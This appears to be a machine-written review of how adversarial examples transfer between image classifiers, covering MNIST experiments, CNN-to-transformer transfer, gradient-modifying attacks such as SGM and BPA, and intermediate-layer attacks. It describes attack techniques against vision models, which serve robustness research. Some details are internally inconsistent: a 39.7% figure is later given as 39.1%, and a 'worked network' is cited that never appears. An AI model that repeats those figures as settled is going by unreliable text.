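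Adversarial training can make a much larger difference than architecture. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. A normally trained ViT had an error rate of 7.5% under plain iterated gradient-sign steps and 90.6% under OPS, the attack that did best on average. For an adversarially trained network, the rates were 39.7% and 60.9%. That network's error rate barely varies among the weaker attacks, so it probably misclassifies most of the 39.7% without any attack. Another method, which first fine-tunes the ResNet-50, raised the adversarially trained network's error rate to 70.8%.

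These results are for transferred examples, so 39.1% is not the network's robust accuracy. An attacker who used the network's own gradients would probably fool it more often.

To isolate the effect of architecture, one would give each design the same adversarial training. This chooses the weights θ to minimise the average, over the training images, of

max loss(x + δ; θ), over all δ within the budget

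and an attack such as PGD searches for the maximum. Depth, width, the activation function, normalisation and attention can all affect the result in two ways. They determine which functions the network can learn, and they shape the gradients that the attack follows during training. If a design masks those gradients, the network trains on weak adversarial examples. A fair test would therefore keep the training images, the number of parameters and the budget equal, and use a strong attack at the end. The two comparisons of undefended networks above do not meet these conditions, so they cannot show which architecture would be the most robust after adversarial training.

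### Transfer needs a baseline

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units, changing each pixel by 0.065 on average. These examples caused an error rate of 20.3% on a network with two layers of 100 units. Examples made for the smaller network transferred less well, causing an error rate of 6.6% on the larger one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the smaller network, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5%, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size.

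To measure transfer, we also have to subtract the errors that the target makes on unaltered images. A linear classifier trained with a very strong weight penalty misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so the first figure is no evidence of transfer.

A linear approximation shows what transfer depends on. Suppose an attacker moves an image by an L₂ distance ε in the direction that lowers the source network's margin fastest. Let θ now stand for the angle between the margin gradients of the source and the target. The target's margin then falls by ε · cos θ times the length of its gradient. If d is the distance at which a direct attack on the target would succeed, the example transfers when

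ε · cos θ > d

The angle is the same in both directions, but the distance d depends on the target, so transfer from one network to another can be easier than transfer back. An attack that minimizes the change stops once it fools the source. Under this approximation, its examples transfer only to targets that are less robust at that image. This fits the results of Su and colleagues, who compared four attacks without a target class. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps the change small, transferred worst, and a single gradient-sign step transferred best.

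### Same data or same design

Szegedy and colleagues also trained three networks on halves of the MNIST training set, A and B on the same 30,000 images and C on the other 30,000. A and C have two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's have 123 and 456. The table shows error rates on test images altered to fool one network, the source, first with the smallest changes that fooled it and then with those changes enlarged to 0.1 per pixel.

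| Made on → tested on | Training images | Layer widths | Smallest changes | Enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | same | different | 26.2% | 98% |
| B → A | same | different | 6.25% | 96% |
| A → C | different | same | 5.9% | 43% |
| C → A | different | same | 8.2% | 27% |
| B → C | different | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → B | different | different | 8.2% | 50% |

(The printed formula for the enlargement divides by the Euclidean length of the change, which would give only 0.0036 per pixel. It should divide by the root-mean-square change.)

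The enlarged changes transferred in every case, causing higher error rates than the 2.6% to 2.8% caused by noise of 0.1 per pixel. The average error rate was 97% for networks trained on the same images. For networks trained on different images, it was 35% when the layer widths were the same and 36% when they differed. Sharing training images therefore made a large difference, but we see no effect from sharing layer widths.

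The smallest changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel for all three networks. Under the linear approximation, if the source and target are equally robust at an image, enlarging the change to 0.1 makes it transfer whenever cos θ exceeds 0.6. Given the 97%, networks A and B probably have closely aligned gradients at most images. The experiment covers only three small, fully connected networks, so it does not show that larger differences in design would have as little effect on transfer.

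### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single vector v that causes errors when added to most images in a dataset. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea, building on DeepFool.

A linear classifier shows why such a vector can exist. Its logits are Wx + b, so adding v to any image changes the logits by the same vector, Wv. If v is large enough, the classifier assigns every image to the class whose logit increases most. This mislabels 90% of images when there are ten equally common classes, but only half when there are two, because images that belong to the assigned class are still labeled correctly. A similar effect can occur in a deep network if its gradients point in similar directions at many images.

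The angle between gradients matters across images, because v has to work on more than one, and also across networks if v is to transfer. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) compare their transfer results with those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for universal perturbations, and report the same relationship among similar architectures, namely CaffeNet, VGG 19, ResNet 101 and GoogLeNet.

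### Transfer between convolutional networks

Folz and colleagues attacked AlexNet, VGG 16, ResNet 50 and Inception v3, each with single gradient-sign steps computed on the other three. VGG 16 was the easiest to fool, followed by ResNet 50, AlexNet and Inception v3. Examples from ResNet 50 transferred best and those from AlexNet worst. Folz and colleagues suggest that an attack transfers when the source network uses all the parts of the image that the target uses.

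Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks and found a different best source, the VGG family. They suggest this is because later networks grew out of VGG's simple convolutional design. Both studies proposed their explanations after seeing the results, and the explanations favour different networks. The studies also used different versions of ResNet and handled image sizes differently, and Su and colleagues note that the best source can change with the attack. Inferring a general ranking from either study would be risky.

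The studies agree, however, that related networks share errors. In the larger study, untargeted adversarial examples almost always transferred between DenseNets of different depths and within the ResNet and VGG families, but transfer to other families was often much lower. These experiments allowed large L∞ changes of up to 0.3. An attacker could identify a hidden network's family by submitting examples made for several families and seeing which succeed.

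### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Mahmood and colleagues found much weaker transfer between transformers and convolutional networks than within either group. For each pair of networks, they ran three attacks and kept the highest rate. The table shows part of their ImageNet results, with an L∞ budget of 0.062:

| Made on | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-50x1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
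|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | | 86.7% |

The difference between convolution and attention cannot fully explain these transfer results. BiT-50x1 is a kind of ResNet, but its adversarial examples fool ResNet-50 less often than the transformer's do.

Pre-training may partly explain why adversarial examples transfer better between some models than others. On CIFAR-10, examples from the largest transformer fooled BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time but a 56-layer ResNet only 13.0% of the time. The transformers and BiT models are pre-trained on a larger image collection, while the ordinary ResNets apparently are not. But shared pre-training does not guarantee transfer, since examples from BiT-50x1 fooled the same transformer only 5.7% of the time.

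Because transfer was weak, one proposed defence picks a transformer or a BiT model at random for each image. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on the transformer always fooled it and fooled the BiT model 26.3% of the time, which would give an average success rate of 63% against the defence. A white-box attack then broke the defence by adding the gradients of both networks, after multiplying the transformer's gradient, pixel by pixel, by a map of the network's attention. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet and 74.0% on CIFAR-10.

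The defence did better against an attacker who saw only labels, improving accuracy under attack by 32.1 percentage points on ImageNet and 66.5 on CIFAR-10 compared with a single model. Some of this gain may come from the random choice, since an attacker who receives different labels for the same image cannot easily locate the decision boundary.

Later attacks have mostly closed the gap. Wang and colleagues used almost the same L∞ budget in 2026, with ResNet-50 as the source. The table shows how often the targets misclassified the resulting images:

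| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| SGM: more gradient through shortcuts | 73.2% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| BPA: smoother derivatives | 96.9% | 84.9% | 41.4% | 65.3% |
| MEF: flat regions of the loss | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
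| OPS: random transformations and noise | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

(Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.)

Ten plain gradient steps transfer worse than one because they fit the source network too closely. Momentum, which adds a share of the earlier gradients to each new one, reduces this effect. MEF searches for images whose neighbours also have a high loss, and OPS uses gradients from randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. The attacks in the table use different amounts of computation, since some compute many gradients at each step. Even so, a ResNet-50 evidently contains enough information to fool a ViT most of the time. The low transfer rates in 2021 depended heavily on the attacks used.

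Making a model return a specific wrong label remains harder than making it return any wrong label. Among the targeted attacks in the same benchmark, L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations at each step, did best against the plain ViT, succeeding 41.5% of the time. It succeeded 80.5% of the time against VGG-16 and 84.3% against Swin. OPS, the best untargeted attack, made the ViT return the chosen label only 13.0% of the time.

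There is also evidence of transfer for adversarial patches, which change one visible area of an image instead of making small changes everywhere. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional object detectors also fool transformer classifiers. It leaves a comparison with random patches to future work, so we cannot tell how many of the errors came from simply covering part of the image.

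### Changing the backward pass

Several of these attacks exploit the source network's architecture. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes how gradients pass through residual blocks. For a block y = x + G(x) and an incoming gradient v, it replaces the usual v + J_Gᵀv with

v + γJ_Gᵀv

with γ between 0 and 1, so a larger share of the gradient comes through the shortcut.

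If two consecutive blocks each have a single coordinate and G has slope 2 in both, the derivative is (1 + 2)(1 + 2) = 9, the sum of four paths that contribute 1, 2, 2 and 4. With γ = ½, each path contributes 1, so the path along both shortcuts supplies a quarter of the gradient instead of a ninth. In general, the contribution of a path through k residual branches is multiplied by γᵏ. The idea is that gradients through many branches depend more on the source network's particular weights and are therefore less useful against other networks.

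In tests by Wang and colleagues, SGM had a higher success rate than the momentum attack it builds on, by 15.3 percentage points on VGG-16, 13.8 on Swin, 4.4 on ViT and only 0.7 on the adversarially trained network.

Other methods alter the derivatives of the activation functions. LinBP treats some ReLUs as if their slope were always 1, which raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 87.7%. BPA replaces the slope of ReLU with that of a smooth function, SiLU, and spreads each max-pooling gradient over the whole block instead of sending it only to the largest value. These derivatives are wrong for the source network, where BPA's success rate was 96.2%, compared with 99.9% for the momentum attack. But on the ViT, BPA almost tripled the success rate. Which ReLUs are off for a given image depends partly on chance in the source's training, so a less exact gradient can produce attacks that transfer better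 to other networks.

An attacker whose source model is a transformer can make a similar change. One method ignores the part of the gradient that comes from the attention weights, so the backward pass treats attention as multiplication by a fixed matrix. It also perturbs only a random selection of patches at a time. Its examples fooled ResNet-50 47.3% of the time and Swin 64.2%. A newer attack, LL2S, also varies the source model's attention at random and reached 76.8% and 92.7%.

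### Attacking a hidden layer

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) record how an existing adversarial example changes the values in one hidden layer, then look for a new perturbation that changes those values as far as possible in the same direction. If Δ′ is the original change in the hidden values and Δ″ the new one, the attack maximises the dot product Δ″·Δ′ within the same L∞ budget.

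In the worked network with two pixels, both hidden units are on at (0.9, 0.3) and the gradient of the margin is (0, −4), so only the second pixel affects the margin there. An existing perturbation of (−0.02, 0.05) changes the hidden values by Δ′ = (−0.07, 0.03). With a budget of 0.05, the perturbation whose hidden change has the largest dot product with Δ′ is (−0.05, 0.05), which changes the hidden values by (−0.10, 0).

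The source network has the same margin under both perturbations. But for a second network whose margin depends on 2(x₁ − x₂), the original perturbation lowers the margin by 0.14 and the new one by 0.20. The new perturbation changes a hidden feature more. This extra change does not lower the source network's margin any further, but another network may rely on that feature.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of a momentum attack with 10 steps followed by 10 of theirs. With a ResNet18 as the source, their method reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% to 37.7% and DenseNet121's from 35.1% to 30.4%. When they started from Carlini and Wagner's attack, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 57.3% and DenseNet121's from 84.4% to 41.7%. (All the percentages in this second test are multiples of 1/96, so it probably used only 96 images.)

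A layer in the middle or later part of the network usually works best. Huang and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. In later layers, the change caused by an ordinary attack more closely resembles the one caused by a perturbation that fools several networks at once, so it is a better guide. But the last layers are nearly linear, and an attack that follows the source network's decision boundary too closely there works less well on other networks.

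They tested the second effect by adding three layers near the end of a ResNet18, once with activation functions and once without. Transfer from the late layers declined less with the activation functions. This controlled change of architecture supports their account, but it concerns which layer of the source network to attack, not how robust the network is.

### Why different networks share errors

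Researchers have proposed three explanations for transfer: similar training data, similar features and similar decision boundaries. Similar boundaries are the most direct explanation. According to Huang and colleagues, Yanpei Liu and co-authors showed in 2016 that the boundaries of different convolutional networks often align, so an example that fools several networks is likely to fool others. When Wang and colleagues combined four convolutional networks as the source, the momentum attack's success rate on the ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. But saying that boundaries align is close to restating that examples transfer, and it doesn't explain why training would align them.

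One possible cause of transfer is that networks use similar features. The attack on hidden layers improves transfer by strengthening changes to features, as one would expect if other networks use related features. But this result is not a direct comparison of two networks' features, and the improvement could also come from fitting the source network's output less closely.

The evidence that transfer depends on the training data is stronger, because the MNIST experiment varied the training images separately from the layer widths. A 2026 result also supports this explanation. The fine-tuning method that did best against the adversarially trained network brings the source network's gradient closer to the direction in which images of a class become more or less probable. Its examples fooled the ViT 75.3% of the time. If a gradient that follows the data more closely transfers better, the networks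 probably share something they learned from the data.

Design and training can still affect transfer between networks that share data. Mahmood and colleagues found that transfer between networks trained on ImageNet ranged from 7.6% to 90.9%. Some of that range reflects how robust each target is, because a target with a larger d is harder to fool at the same angle. Measuring how much architecture affects the angle itself would require comparing the gradients of networks that share their data and training method and are equally robust at the images tested.
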